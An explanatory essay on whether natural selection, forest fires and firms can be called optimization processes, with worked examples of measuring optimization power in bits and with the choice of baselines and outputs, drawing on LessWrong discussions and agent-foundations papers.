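# Are natural selection, forest fires and firms optimization processes?

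## What it means to call a process an optimizer

In mathematics, optimization means finding the best option in a set. Some writers use the word more widely, for processes in nature and society that regularly produce results nobody would expect from chance. Many of them work in agent foundations, a field that tries to precisely define goals, choice and agency. Their usual example is natural selection, but some add forest fires, and others add markets, factories and companies. None of these is plainly a single mind choosing among options, so the label needs some justification. Does treating a fire or a firm as an optimizer help us predict or explain more about it?

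An optimization problem consists of a set of options and a function that scores them, and the task is to find the option with the best score. The scoring function, or any other ranking of outcomes as better or worse, is called the objective. Suppose a lifeguard is standing at the water's edge, and a swimmer is in trouble 40 metres along the beach and 30 metres out. The lifeguard runs at 5 metres per second and swims at 1. The options are the points where the lifeguard could enter the water, and the objective is the time it takes to reach the swimmer, where less is better. Swimming straight from the start takes 50 seconds. Running until level with the swimmer and then swimming takes 38 seconds. The best option is to enter the water about 6 metres before that point, which takes roughly 37.4 seconds.

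Calling something an optimizer may mean that it solves an optimization problem. A lifeguard does this by working out the times for several entry points and picking the quickest, and a computer can do it by running through the same list. Each system contains representations of the options and something that compares them.

Or someone who calls a process an optimizer may mean only that its behaviour matches the solution to an optimization problem. This is usually called as-if maximization. A ray of light passing from air into water bends at the surface, and the same geometry that fixes the lifeguard's entry point makes its path the quickest one between its two ends. The ray does this without comparing paths. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives a larger example from economics, which it takes from the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who credits it to the economist Joseph Stiglitz.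 Under the theoretical conditions in which a market could reach an optimal outcome, a planner running a linear optimization algorithm could reach one too. The planner would have to solve for millions or billions of variables, which nobody in the market does.

Calling a system an optimizer can also mean that an observer can predict it well by supposing that it aims at something. This claim is separate from the other two. A chess champion plays imperfectly, so the moves do not match the solution to chess, but anyone can predict that the champion will beat a novice. And a computer may be working on an optimization problem while a bystander who does not know the objective can predict nothing from that fact. Arguments about whether evolution "really" optimizes often confuse these claims. In *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, an old discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant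 noticed that people were using several different criteria and proposed that everyone stop using the phrase and say what they meant.

### Small targets in a large space

The wider use of the word owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and the founder of LessWrong. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses the example of a Toyota Corolla. It contains about 10^29 atoms, and almost every way of arranging them would not produce a vehicle. Even among the arrangements that run, most would suit a driver less well than the Corolla does. Shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always give a car without a working air conditioner. Whatever produced the Corolla therefore hit a very small target in a very large space of possibilities. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, another 2008 essay, Yudkowsky says that the space may consist of possible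 designs, as in invention, or possible futures, as in planning.

An optimization process, on this account, brings about outcomes that rank high on some objective and would be unlikely if outcomes were picked at random. Cars are unlikely in this sense, even though they are unsurprising once a car industry exists. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) measures optimization in bits, with more bits needed to hit a smaller target set of outcomes.

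Yudkowsky's two main examples of optimization processes are human intelligence and natural selection. Selection favours more efficient replicators, while people want a much longer and messier list of things. Selection also needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Neither process has to reach the best possible result. The Corolla, for example, is optimized even though faster and safer cars are possible.

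Yudkowsky treats the label "optimizer" as an approximation for both evolution and human beings, because neither has a consistent utility function (a numerical score for every outcome). The label fails altogether when three variants of a gene displace one another in a cycle, with A displacing B, B displacing C and C displacing A. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can interpret a population as optimizing while it goes through this cycle, because it is not moving up any ranking.

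The argument from improbability reminded some of Yudkowsky's listeners of creationists' claim that no amount of shaking a box of atoms will produce a rabbit. Yudkowsky agrees that shaking won't produce one, but in his view creationists leave out selection, which accumulates complexity over billions of years by keeping some chance mutations and discarding others. An improbable result is therefore evidence that some process was at work, but the result alone does not show what kind.

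Yudkowsky also gives a different test in the 2008 post. He suggests treating a process as an optimizer if knowing its goals makes prediction easier than knowing the details of its internal state and actions does. Someone playing Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, can predict that they will lose without being able to predict the final position. But predicting where the balls on a billiards table will stop normally requires following the collisions one by one.

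LessWrong's *Optimization* entry, which Yudkowsky last edited on 28 May 2026, opens with this test. It defines optimization as "a viewpoint we take on a process", which is useful when supposing a target makes properties of the outcome easy to predict. The chess players are now Magnus Carlsen and the program Stockfish, and a ball rolling down a complicated mountain has replaced the billiards. The best way to predict how far the ball gets is to follow the slope and the ball's momentum until it sticks in a pit. Supposing that the ball is trying to reach the bottom gives wrong predictions, because it doesn't steer around pits on the way. The entry therefore calls Stockfish "more of an optimizer" than the ball, which makes optimization a matter of degree.

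The change of emphasis matters because a process can hit a small target whoever is watching, whereas a viewpoint that helps one observer may be useless to another who knows the mechanism better. The entry also doesn't keep to the viewpoint throughout. Its second sentence describes optimization processes as searching for actions and plans that they predict will reach improbable targets, which is the language of solving a problem. In natural selection, variants arise and some leave more copies, without any prediction. Yet a few paragraphs later the entry counts selection as a "naturally occurring optimizer" with an implicit preference for better replicators.

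A smaller difference is in the measure. The older LessWrong wiki text, which *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) quotes, uses the number of random tries it would take to find an equally good solution. The current entry uses how surprising the result would be if no optimization process were present. Imagining that absence is easy enough for a car but much harder for a species or a fire.

### Selection, fire and the firm

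Natural selection occurs wherever things copy themselves, the copies vary, offspring inherit the variations, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Those variants become more common. Biologists call this success fitness, which in the simplest version is an individual's number of surviving offspring, or the average number for a type. No mind directs the process, and Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, observes in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) that evolution has no centre and no target written down anywhere, yet is plainly different from the ordinary chemistry of a planet's surface. Selection is the standard example because of what it produces. A cat's anatomy looks designed, and it is far more intricate than the process of mutation, recombination and reproduction behind it. Selection can also drive a population to extinction.

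A forest fire has no mind and no design. Heat drives flammable gas out of wood and leaves, the gas burns and heats the fuel next to it, and the fire spreads as long as it reaches fuel dry enough to burn. According to the USDA Forest Service's *Misconceptions around strategy* (2025), lightning started California's 2021 Tamarack Fire in a wilderness area, and the fire burned nearly 70,000 acres and destroyed 24 structures. Fires that start in very different places and ways all leave burnt forest behind. But a fire builds nothing, and it is not obvious what it would mean for one fire to do better than another. Altair is willing to count such processes as optimization. When a reader suggested that a solar flare would qualify under the definition in the 2023 draft, Altair thought it probably would, because Altair treats optimization as a weaker property than agency, one that covers even balls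 rolling into basins. The LessWrong entry, by contrast, uses a rolling ball to show where the idea stops being useful.

Of the three cases, the firm fits the description "non-agentic" least. Its managers have goals, and some of them literally solve optimization problems, with spreadsheets and scheduling software. It is unclear whether the firm as a whole has an objective, such as profit, that its conduct follows even when its members want promotion, a quiet life or a good product. The LessWrong discussion *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?* raises a similar question. It asks whether markets merely organize the optimizing power of human intelligence, and then why one optimization process could not run on top of another and still be a different process.

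In a comment under the 2008 post, Yudkowsky gave two reasons for speaking of "optimization processes" instead of "optimizers". One was natural selection. The other was that no single person or crew can produce a nuclear power plant, which takes an economy and a history of science. The terms are still not settled. Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, tries to keep "optimizer" for cases in which one can trace the optimizing to a particular region of a larger system. A chess program on a laptop easily meets that test, but it is much less clear which region of a burning forest would be doing the optimizing.

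### Do forest fires have outputs?

The three cases appeared together in a 2012 discussion under a LessWrong post. Altair was trying to express Yudkowsky's measure mathematically, an attempt that *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) called promising but inconclusive. The measure requires specifying what would have happened without the process. Altair could more or less imagine this for an AI in a sealed box, but found it harder for evolution or a forest fire.

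A commenter suggested looking only at the system's output, meaning what the process chooses or produces, rather than what follows from it. For example, an AI that acts through a network cable outputs signals, and one can ask how well it did compared with the other signals it might have sent. Altair replied that many optimization processes, such as forest fires, natural selection and car factories, have no clear boundaries and no list of possible outputs.

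The factory is a surprising member of that list because it produces cars. But it is hard to say what the factory chooses. It could be the design of the car, the number of cars, the layout of the production line or the wages, and each answer gives a different set of options to compare. Natural selection raises the same difficulty. The commenter dealt with it by picking an answer, saying that one could treat selection as producing either genomes or whole organisms, and measure accordingly.

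The commenter had no answer for fire, but suggested that if fires don't fit the model, perhaps it isn't useful to think of them in this way. That might even be a good sign, since a concept that fitted everything would be too broad. Altair disagreed, arguing that fires consistently lead to one small part of the range of possible futures, the part with burnt forests in it. Altair guessed that fires might be minimizers of chemical energy, scored by how many carbon-based molecules they turn into carbon dioxide. But Altair was not satisfied with a score that people can name only because they are clever enough to think of it, and wanted a procedure that would find it. The commenter ended with a looser rule, that one should define the process in whichever way helps most in understanding the world.

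### Standards of usefulness

That rule is sensible but needs to be more specific, because it is easy to feel that one has understood something when one hasn't. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out under Yudkowsky's 2008 post that, without tight limits on which preferences to consider, any behaviour at all could pass for the optimization of something. Another commenter, in the 2014 discussion of *What is optimization power, formally?*, gave the example of a rock, which could be said to optimize lying around and occasionally falling. Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that a belief about a system's preferences has to make predictions beforehand, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. The belief that Carlsen will win meets this requirement. So one standard is whether the description yields new predictions that the observer did not first have to infer from the behaviour in question.

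Yudkowsky took a related standard, economy of description, from minimum message length, a formal version of Occam's razor. A statement of what a system wants and how capable it is should be included if it shortens the full description of the system's behaviour, even after counting the length of the statement itself. "It stays where it is" already describes the rock's behaviour, so adding that the rock wants to stay there only makes the description longer.

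The description should also correctly predict what would happen under changed conditions. Suppose a fence closes off the stretch of beach where the lifeguard would have entered the water. A lifeguard who solves the problem finds the best remaining entry point. One who enters at a certain spot only out of habit runs into the fence, although the two behaved identically until that day. By the same reasoning, a commenter on *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) would not call a bottle cap an optimizer, because it keeps water in the bottle only until something in its surroundings changes.

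Calling a process an optimizer should help us predict how it will respond when conditions change. If a firm maximizes profit, we should be able to say what it will do when a tax rises or a competitor closes. If selection maximizes fitness, a biologist should be able to predict how a population will change when its food supply does. If a fire minimizes chemical energy, knowing this should help a fire crew predict where the front will go when the wind turns better than they could from a map of the fuel, slope and weather alone.

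## Measuring optimization when a process has no clear output

Yudkowsky measures optimization by how small a target a process hits. He ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and finds what share are at least as good as the one the process reached. The process's optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of that share's reciprocal.

In 2012, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong worked through an example with eight equally likely outcomes, whose values are the whole numbers from 0 to 7. Suppose the process brings about the outcome with value 6. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so the share is 1/4, the reciprocal is 4, and the score is log2 4, or 2 bits. The outcome with value 4 scores only 1 bit, because half of the outcomes are at least as good. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0.

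Taking the logarithm keeps the numbers manageable and lets bits from independent tasks be added. If a process hits a target covering 1/4 of the outcomes in one task and 1/8 in another, it has hit a target covering 1/32 of the combined outcomes, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

If some outcomes are likelier than others, we add up probabilities instead of counting. The general formula, in the form that MacDermott (2023) gives in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, amounts to this:

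optimization power = log2 (1 / P), where P is the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one.

The calculation needs an objective that ranks the outcomes, a measure that sets how much each outcome counts, and a baseline that gives the probability of each outcome without the process. With a short list of equally likely outcomes, the measure and the baseline are equivalent, and it is easy to forget that someone had to choose them.

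Armstrong shows how much the score depends on which outputs are counted as possible. In one example, a machine has to print a whole number, and smaller numbers are better. It prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, 0 is the best of 10 billion numbers and the machine scores 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it scores 66 bits, although the task is no harder.

The measure also ignores how much computing a problem takes. A commenter on Armstrong's earlier post, *How to measure optimisation power*, compared subtraction with finding values that make a long logical formula true, which can take an enormous amount of computing. One can set up the two problems so that a random guess has the same chance of solving either, and then both solutions earn the same number of bits. Armstrong himself complained in that post that a solution's rarity doesn't measure its value. A solution might be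 ten thousand bits harder to find than the one people already have, and only a tiny bit better.

A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* also raises a statistical objection. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and we observe a 10-bit outcome. Chance alone would produce something that good only once in 1,024 tries. Yet the outcome is evidence against an optimizer, because an optimizer would have done far better. To infer that an optimizer is present, we need to know what it would produce as well as what would happen without it.

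### What would the world be like without the process?

Yudkowsky's baseline describes what would happen "in the absence of optimization". In 2012 Altair asked whether this means that the matter making up the process has disappeared, that the matter is still there but not acting (and if so, what counts as not acting), or that the process never existed. An AI in a sealed box could send nothing, but evolution and forest fires have no such obvious way of not acting.

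Removing the burning matter from a forest fire would mean removing part of the forest. Removing only the heat leaves the forest unburnt but still dry, so it may catch fire later. The options differ more for natural selection. If organisms stopped reproducing, there would soon be no population to examine. If they kept reproducing but no variant had an advantage, some variants would still spread and others would vanish by chance. Biologists call this drift, and it represents the absence of selection much better than a lifeless planet does.

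Armstrong raised the related problem that a complete description of an outcome includes whether the process existed, so a world with the process and a world without it never have the same outcome. We have to ignore some details before we can match them up. This is easy for a forest fire, since we can record only which places burnt. It is harder for natural selection, because a world in which mammals never evolved has no poorly adapted cat to compare with ours.

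Comparing what happens with and without a process can mislead, even when everyone agrees on what removing the process means. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Daniel Filan imagines playing a decent game of Go while the champion Shin Jinseo stands behind, ready to take over if Filan dies or starts playing badly. Filan's side would be more likely to win without Filan, but it would be absurd to conclude that Filan is trying to lose. Fires can have backups too. If a storm has lit ten fires in the same dry valley, putting out any one of them may change very little, so removing one fire at a time would attribute almost none of the burning to each.

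Filan thinks that the definition in *The ground of optimization*, which uses basins of attraction, handles the Go case correctly.

### Random output as a baseline

The commenter who told Altair in 2012 to look only at a process's output also proposed a baseline in which the process stays in place but random noise replaces its output. An AI on a one-gigabit cable has 2 to the power of a billion options, one for each signal it could send in a second. A person's options might be all the patterns of nerve signals the brain could send down the spinal cord. The commenter's measure was the expected utility of what the process did (the value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities) minus the average expected utility of all its options.

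This has the advantage of separating good choices from physical strength. Someone whose nerves are damaged has no option that raises an arm, so failing to raise it doesn't lower their score. Another commenter, Alex Mennen, pointed out that, awkwardly, the same paralysis would lower the score if the damage were in the brain instead of the nerves.

Mennen also improved the formula. Utilities have no natural unit, so multiplying them all by ten leaves the preferences unchanged but makes the commenter's difference ten times larger. Mennen proposed dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the options' utilities, having rejected the average because dividing by it makes no sense when it is zero or negative. In Armstrong's case with eight outcomes, the average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.29, so the outcome worth 6 scores (6 − 3.5) / 2.29, or about 1.09. Multiplying every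 utility by ten or adding 100 to each doesn't change this score.

Altair had already considered random output and did not think it was right. The commenter answered the complaint about missing boundaries and outputs by saying that nobody can define an optimization process without defining its output, so choosing an output is part of the description. The commenter's best suggestion for fire was to compare a burning surface's rate of combining with oxygen to the average rate for surfaces in whatever reference class one prefers. I don't think this makes the idea work, because it compares a fire with things that are not on fire instead of comparing what the fire did with what else it could have done.

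Altair next objected to counting every option equally. If we know only that there are n possible outputs, it is correct to give each a probability of 1/n, but we usually know more than that. The commenter replied that the weights are not probabilities. They put the options on an equal footing so that we can judge how well a process chose by comparing its choice with the alternatives. The real probabilities would be useless for this, since the process was always going to choose what it chose. This reply is fair when we are given the list of options, but lists are easy to pad. A firm that picks the best of four plans scores 2 bits, but if an analyst splits the worst plan into thirteen minor variants, the same decision is the best of sixteen and scores 4.

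Altair also argued that random output is a strange stand-in for doing nothing because it can be very destructive. A car with random inputs jerks around and hits things, whereas a car with no capability just sits there. The commenter agreed about the car but distinguished zero intelligence, which is like someone blindly fiddling with the controls, from a parked car with nobody at the wheel. The commenter added that most random decisions do no harm unless they are connected to something like a bulldozer, which skilled people have already designed to have large effects. A factory is full of such machines, so the choice between a random and an idle baseline matters a great deal there.

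### Ten mutations

The commenter did offer a workable method for natural selection. It starts by listing the mutations that arose in a population over some period and noting which became fixed, meaning that they spread to every member. It then compares the population's fitness with that of hypothetical populations that had kept a different subset of those mutations.

Ten mutations have 2^10, or 1,024, subsets. Suppose the subset that the population retained ranks fourth by fitness. Then four of the 1,024 subsets, including the retained one, are at least as fit. That share is 1/256, so we measure selection's optimization as 8 bits.

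This baseline amounts to tossing a coin for each mutation, which is not what happens without selection. By drift alone, a new mutation with no effect on fitness becomes fixed with a probability of one divided by the number of gene copies in the population, or 1 in 100 if there are 100 copies. If each of the four best subsets contains exactly three mutations, and the mutations spread or vanish independently, drift would produce one of those subsets about once in 270,000 tries. Measured against drift, selection therefore gets 18 bits instead of 8.

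Correcting the baseline for drift can also lower the score. Suppose all ten mutations are harmful and selection removes every one. The empty subset is the best of 1,024, so selection scores 10 bits against the coin-toss baseline. But drift alone would have removed all ten about 90% of the time, and against that baseline selection scores only 0.15 bits. The coin-toss baseline overstates selection's effect when it removes mutations that would probably have disappeared by chance, and understates it when it spreads rare, useful ones.

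### A hundred cells of forest

Suppose a forest is divided into 100 cells, the objective is the number of cells that burn, and a fire burns all of them. If the baseline is a coin toss for each cell, only one of the 2^100 possible patterns is as good as the actual one, so the measure for the fire is 100 bits of optimization.

The 100-bit score mostly reflects how finely the map divides the forest. If the same forest is divided into 400 cells, the same fire scores 400 bits. The coin-toss baseline also treats neighbouring cells as independent, so it counts their burning together as an unlikely coincidence, when heat spreading from one to the next explains it. The measure also gives strange results for smaller fires. A fire that burns 50 of the 100 cells scores less than 1 bit, because random tossing burns at least that many more than half the time.

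A more natural baseline is the same forest without the fire. If a forest that nobody has lit burns down in one year out of 1,000, the fire's score is log2 1,000, or about 10 bits. This score counts everything that followed from ignition, including the part that was due to dry fuel and wind. It also depends on the period we measure over. The chance that such a forest burns at least once in a century is about 9.5%, so the fire's score over that period is only 3.4 bits.

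Alternatively, we could take the lit, dry forest as the baseline. If forests in this condition burn completely nine times out of ten, the fire scores about 0.15 bits of optimization. The baseline already includes the fuel, the weather and the spark, so the score reflects only that this fire didn't happen to go out.

The objective is as questionable as the baselines, because it is post hoc. Nobody would have proposed "burn as many cells as possible" without having seen what fires do. As Altair says in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, the target is an input to the measure, so the result does not show whether the target was chosen after the fact. Against the coin-toss baseline, any pattern of burnt and unburnt cells would score 100 bits if someone ranked that pattern first.

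### A day at the car factory

Suppose a car consists of 30 parts, each of which fits in only one of 30 places. There are 30 factorial ways to arrange them, about 2.7 × 10^32, and only one works. Compared with a random arrangement, one finished car represents about 108 bits of optimization. If the factory makes 200 cars in a day, and we treat them as independent, the day's output represents more than 21,000 bits.

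It is not obvious whether to treat the cars as independent. Yudkowsky noticed this problem with the chess computer Deep Blue, which has to find good moves afresh in every game, while its programmers had to write the program only once. A car's design is also made only once, however many cars are built from it. Someone interested in the designers might count 108 bits for the whole production run, while someone interested in the assembly line might count them again for every car.

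If the baseline is shuffled parts, the factory gets credit for the entire difference between a car and a heap of components. That includes the design, the workers' training and the layout of the line, much of which may have come from other firms. Using an idle workforce as the baseline keeps the design and machinery in place, so the factory gets credit only for what its workers did that day. But if idle workers are certain to produce no cars, P is zero and even one car counts as infinitely many bits, so a factory that makes one car scores the same as a factory that makes 200. The score is finite only if we allow some chance that cars appear anyway. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the machines would finish the day's cars unattended, finishing them counts as about 10 bits.

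Neither baseline measures how well the factory is run. To measure that, we would have to compare the managers' decisions with others they could have made. If they had 64 feasible production schedules and picked the second most profitable, their choice represents 5 bits of optimization. An accountant could check the ranking.

### Is a ranking enough?

Yudkowsky's formula uses only the order of the outcomes. MacDermott thought a measure should also reflect how much better one outcome is than another, since coming second out of three is more impressive if second place is nearly as good as first. One attempt used the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one, counting utility from the worst outcome upwards. In Armstrong's example, the outcomes worth 6 and 7 supply 13 of the 28 units, which gives the outcome worth 6 about 1.1 bits.

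This score is flawed because adding a terrible but impossible outcome to the list changes it, when an impossible outcome should make no difference. MacDermott wrote that this could push the score arbitrarily low, but adding an outcome worth minus a million to the example raises the score to almost exactly 2 bits, the figure from the ranking alone.

MacDermott also examined a proposal by John Wentworth, another agent foundations researcher, to convert utilities into probabilities so that maximizing utility is equivalent to minimizing a quantity in bits. The equivalence is exact, but the extra bits are just the extra units of utility relabeled, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits.

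Later in 2023, MacDermott and a co-author listed the properties they wanted from a measure of optimization. Among other things, it should not depend on the units of utility or on where zero is, it should be zero when expected utility is unchanged, and it should rise whenever expected utility rises. They proved that any measure with all the properties they listed is just expected utility on a new scale, with zero at the baseline. Mennen's 2012 formula is essentially of this kind. The proof suggests that there may be no separate quantity of "optimization" to discover in the way that Claude Shannon discovered a measure of information, although it doesn't make measures like Mennen's wrong.

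They also gave an example in which measuring optimization only by how outcomes rank gives the wrong result. Three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely under the baseline. One action is certain to bring about the middle outcome, and another gives even odds of the best and the worst. The first action has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2, but it scores 0.58 bits, while the gamble averages 0.79.

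Altair argues that only agents need to compare gambles. An agent has to decide whether a chance of something excellent is worth the risk of something bad, so it needs numbers for how good or bad each outcome is. Natural selection doesn't make such decisions. Mutations occur and some of the organisms that carry them die, so Altair thinks an ordering of states is enough to describe where the process is going.

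For selection, though, biologists also want to predict how fast a fitter type will spread, and an ordering leaves that out. Suppose that 1% of a population belongs to a fitter type, and that both types have constant fitness. The ordering of the two types is the same whether the advantage is 10% or 1%, but after 50 generations the fitter type makes up about 54% of the population in the first case and only 1.6% in the second.

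A recent definition does include the size of the differences. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a powerful AI optimizes for a flawed version of human values. It defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a starting distribution over states, a function that scores the states, and a number k for optimizing power, and returns a new distribution. When k is zero, the distribution stays the same. As k grows, the expected score never falls, and the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring states. One example, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the starting probability of each state x by e^(k × score of x), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

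This is the textbook formula for selection among types with constant fitness, if k is the number of generations and the score is the logarithm of fitness. It gives the 54% and 1.6% above. The baseline is then the population's starting composition, which a biologist can measure. The two formulas no longer match when a type's fitness depends on how common each type is (frequency dependence), because the scores then change as the population does.

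The same formula works for a fire but is much less informative. If a burnt forest scores 1 and an unburnt one scores 0, raising the chance of burning from 1 in 1,000 to 9 in 10 takes a k of about 9.1. Nothing in the forest corresponds to this number, and it adds no information beyond the two probabilities used to calculate it.

### Baselines that depend on what one knows

In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair accepts that the baseline depends on the question. He imagines space probes that land on a foggy planet and roll long distances until they cluster together. To an observer who expected them to stay roughly where they landed, the clustering is surprising and counts as many bits of optimization. Once the observer learns that the planet has craters, the clustering is expected. Altair also considers a rocket flying home from the planet. We could suppose that it might have ended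 up anywhere in space, or only in places its fuel could take it. The more we assume, the fewer bits its return counts as.

Some readers of MacDermott's post objected that if optimization is a fact about the world, it shouldn't shrink when we learn more. One argued that someone who knew everything would never see an optimizer. Another reader argued that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem", because it has to include whatever makes some tasks harder than others.

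A reply in the same discussion gave the example of a tidying robot. Suppose we think a messy room has only a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without the robot. If we put the robot in and the room becomes tidy, we credit it with 11 bits of optimization. Knowing exactly how the robot works doesn't reduce this number, because the baseline is a room without the robot. The reply added that we don't even have to imagine that room, because we can run a controlled experiment with the same mess, once with the robot and once without. This is a good answer for anything an experimenter can add or remove without changing the rest.

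Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* measures optimization without removing anything. It takes many possible starting states of the system, lets each run for the same length of time, and finds how far up the ordering they move on average. For any particular history, it counts only the movement beyond that average. The difficulty is now choosing the starting states. A forest fire will score high if most of them are wet, unlit forests, but not if most are dry forests with lightning overhead.

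In the same draft, Altair suggests finding where the optimizing happens by disturbing one part of a system at a time and checking whether the result still comes about. If you destroyed any square mile of the Earth's surface, living things would fill it in again, so Altair concludes that evolution is an optimizer without a location. This partly answers the worry about boundaries, since it shows that a process without a boundary can still be tested.

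Dovetail now uses "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. A population that gains 8 bits over 800 generations therefore has a power of 0.01 bits per generation. The change makes it easier to compare slow processes with fast ones, but the bits are still measured against a baseline. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) instead measures how goal-directed a system is within a causal model or a decision process. This requires the modeller to specify the decision variables beforehand, and a forest fire has no obvious candidates.

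### Which cases have a defensible output and baseline?

Of the three, natural selection has the best claim to being an optimization process. Its output can be the set of variants that a population ends up with, and the baseline can be drift or the starting population. We can then ask how much selection contributed beyond luck and history, a question biologists were asking long before the term "optimization power" was used.

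*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) criticizes the common method of counting the sites in a genome where a change would reduce fitness. The method assigns 2 bits to each such site because DNA has four letters. At least 7% of the human genome is under selection of this kind, so the method gives about 49 megabytes, or the text of some 80 books.

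Their counterexample is a model in which a population starts with a random genome and improves by one mutation at a time until no single change can help. If the genome has 5 million sites that don't affect one another, the population always reaches the best possible genome, changing about three quarters of the letters along the way. If every site affects the value of every other, the population gets stuck after about 17 mutations. In both cases, changing any single site would then reduce fitness, so the counting method gives 10 million bits, even though selection changed only about one letter in 300,000 in the second genome and left the rest random.

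Yudkowsky's formula does better here, with genomes as the output and random genomes as the baseline. It gives 10 million bits in the first case and roughly 24 in the second, since all we know about the final genome there is that it is fitter than its 15 million nearest neighbours. Peck and Waxman propose their own measure. Their baseline is an observer who knows the fitness of every type but doesn't know that fitter types tend to spread. They measure how much this observer's uncertainty about an organism falls when the observer takes the theory of natural selection into account. This is a baseline of ignorance, like Altair's foggy planet, but it suits their purpose because it isolates what the theory adds.

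For a firm, a single decision is a defensible choice of output. A production schedule, a price or a warehouse location has a list of alternatives that we can rank by profit. We can then compare the firm's choice with its other feasible options or with what a rival did. The firm as a whole has no such list, and a total of 21,000 bits a day reflects how unlikely cars are more than how well the firm is managed.

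A fire has a reasonable baseline but no output in the required sense. Comparing lit and unlit forests is a useful way to measure how much difference ignition makes, but it requires only the two probabilities and would work equally well for a flood or a landslide. If a fire crew already knows that forests in this condition burn completely nine times out of ten, scoring the fire at 0.15 bits gives them no new information.

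## Proposed definitions tried on selection, fire and firms

If we identify optimization by comparing the world with and without a process, we assume that whatever makes an outcome much more likely is optimizing for it. Filan challenged this assumption with two examples in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018). One is a lid screwed onto a bottle of water. Without the lid, the water would evaporate or spill, so the lid makes the water much more likely to stay in. But the lid is just a rigid object made by someone who wanted to keep the water in.

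By Yudkowsky's standard of economical description, the lid is not an optimizer, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is shorter than any description that mentions goals. Filan was uncomfortable with this solution. A system might pursue a goal badly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code, and Filan thought such a system should still count as an optimizer.

The other example is Filan's liver, which is too complex for a short description. Without it, Filan would die and earn nothing. Given how the rest of his body works, the liver could also do very little differently that would make him much richer. By the with-and-without comparison, the liver would count as very good at optimizing his bank balance. But it actually cleans the blood, makes proteins and helps with digestion, and his income is a side effect.

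The lid and liver examples have counterparts in forests and firms. A river keeps fire off the far bank, and a factory would lose money if its boiler failed in January, but nobody thinks the river is trying to save trees or the boiler is pursuing profit.

Filan's readers tried to repair the definition. One suggested that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two possible responses, and link what it senses to how it responds in a way that tends to raise the objective. The lid fails this test because it senses nothing, and the liver fails as an optimizer of the bank account because it senses only the blood. The same reader admitted that bubbles in boiling water would qualify if we say that they have the "option" of moving some other way, and the same doubt applies to flames.

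Filan wanted to tell whether a program optimizes by inspecting it before running it. LessWrong's test of predictability doesn't help with this, because someone who has the source code can work out the program's behaviour mechanically. Filan therefore hoped for a definition based on internal workings, but wrote in a later review that nobody had developed one, as far as Filan knew.

### Search guided by an explicit objective

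*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) proposes the best-known definition, as part of asking when a trained neural network is itself an optimizer. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and behaviour that happens to maximize something is not enough. A bottle lid is not an optimizer because it runs no algorithm, but the person who considered various ways of closing the bottle and chose the lid was one.

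A forest fire fails this test because burning wood contains neither a list of options nor anything that scores them. Most natural systems probably fail it too. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) points out that the vast majority of dynamic systems that nobody built have no objective function that an observer can rely on.

Managers who pick the cheapest supplier from a spreadsheet easily qualify as optimizers. Less formal management is harder to classify. Computer models of managers' search mostly use hill-climbing, in which a manager tries a change to the current plan and keeps it if results improve. Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, proposes an alternative based on the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people stop at the first option that is good enough. Someone who does that is searching, but only for an acceptable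 score, which need not be high. Even if every manager is an optimizer, the firm as a whole may not be.

Natural selection is an awkward case. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as an optimizer, writing that, to a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness (reproductive success, including the copies of one's genes that relatives pass on). Evolution produced human brains, which are optimizers with objectives of their own, as when people decide not to have children. But they caution in a footnote that the real situation is more complicated and that the analogy won't stand up to intense scrutiny. They also don't say where in evolution fitness is explicitly represented.

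### Fowler and Byrnes on evolution

In *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, Stephen Fowler gave three arguments for this point, calling one weak and two strong.

The weak argument is that evolution has no separate optimizing system. When a person designs a bottle cap, the designer is separate from the cap. Evolution is a change in how common different gene variants are, and nothing separate makes that change. We could say the system optimizes itself, but then the system is something like all the matter on the Earth's surface, which is not what people mean by evolution.

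One strong argument against calling evolution an optimization process is that it has no explicit objective. An engineer who trains a neural network writes down a loss function, a formula that scores the network's errors, but no such formula for fitness exists in nature.

The other is that evolution has no fixed direction. Yudkowsky had already accepted this for gene variants that displace one another in a cycle. Fowler gives the throat colours of side-blotched lizards as an example, and compares such cycles to the Lazy River, a theme-park ride in which underwater fans push water around a level loop. At any one spot, a floating ball moves as if it were going downhill, but it comes back to where it started. What evolution favours depends on what has already evolved, so Fowler concluded that it can't be an objective stored inside the system.

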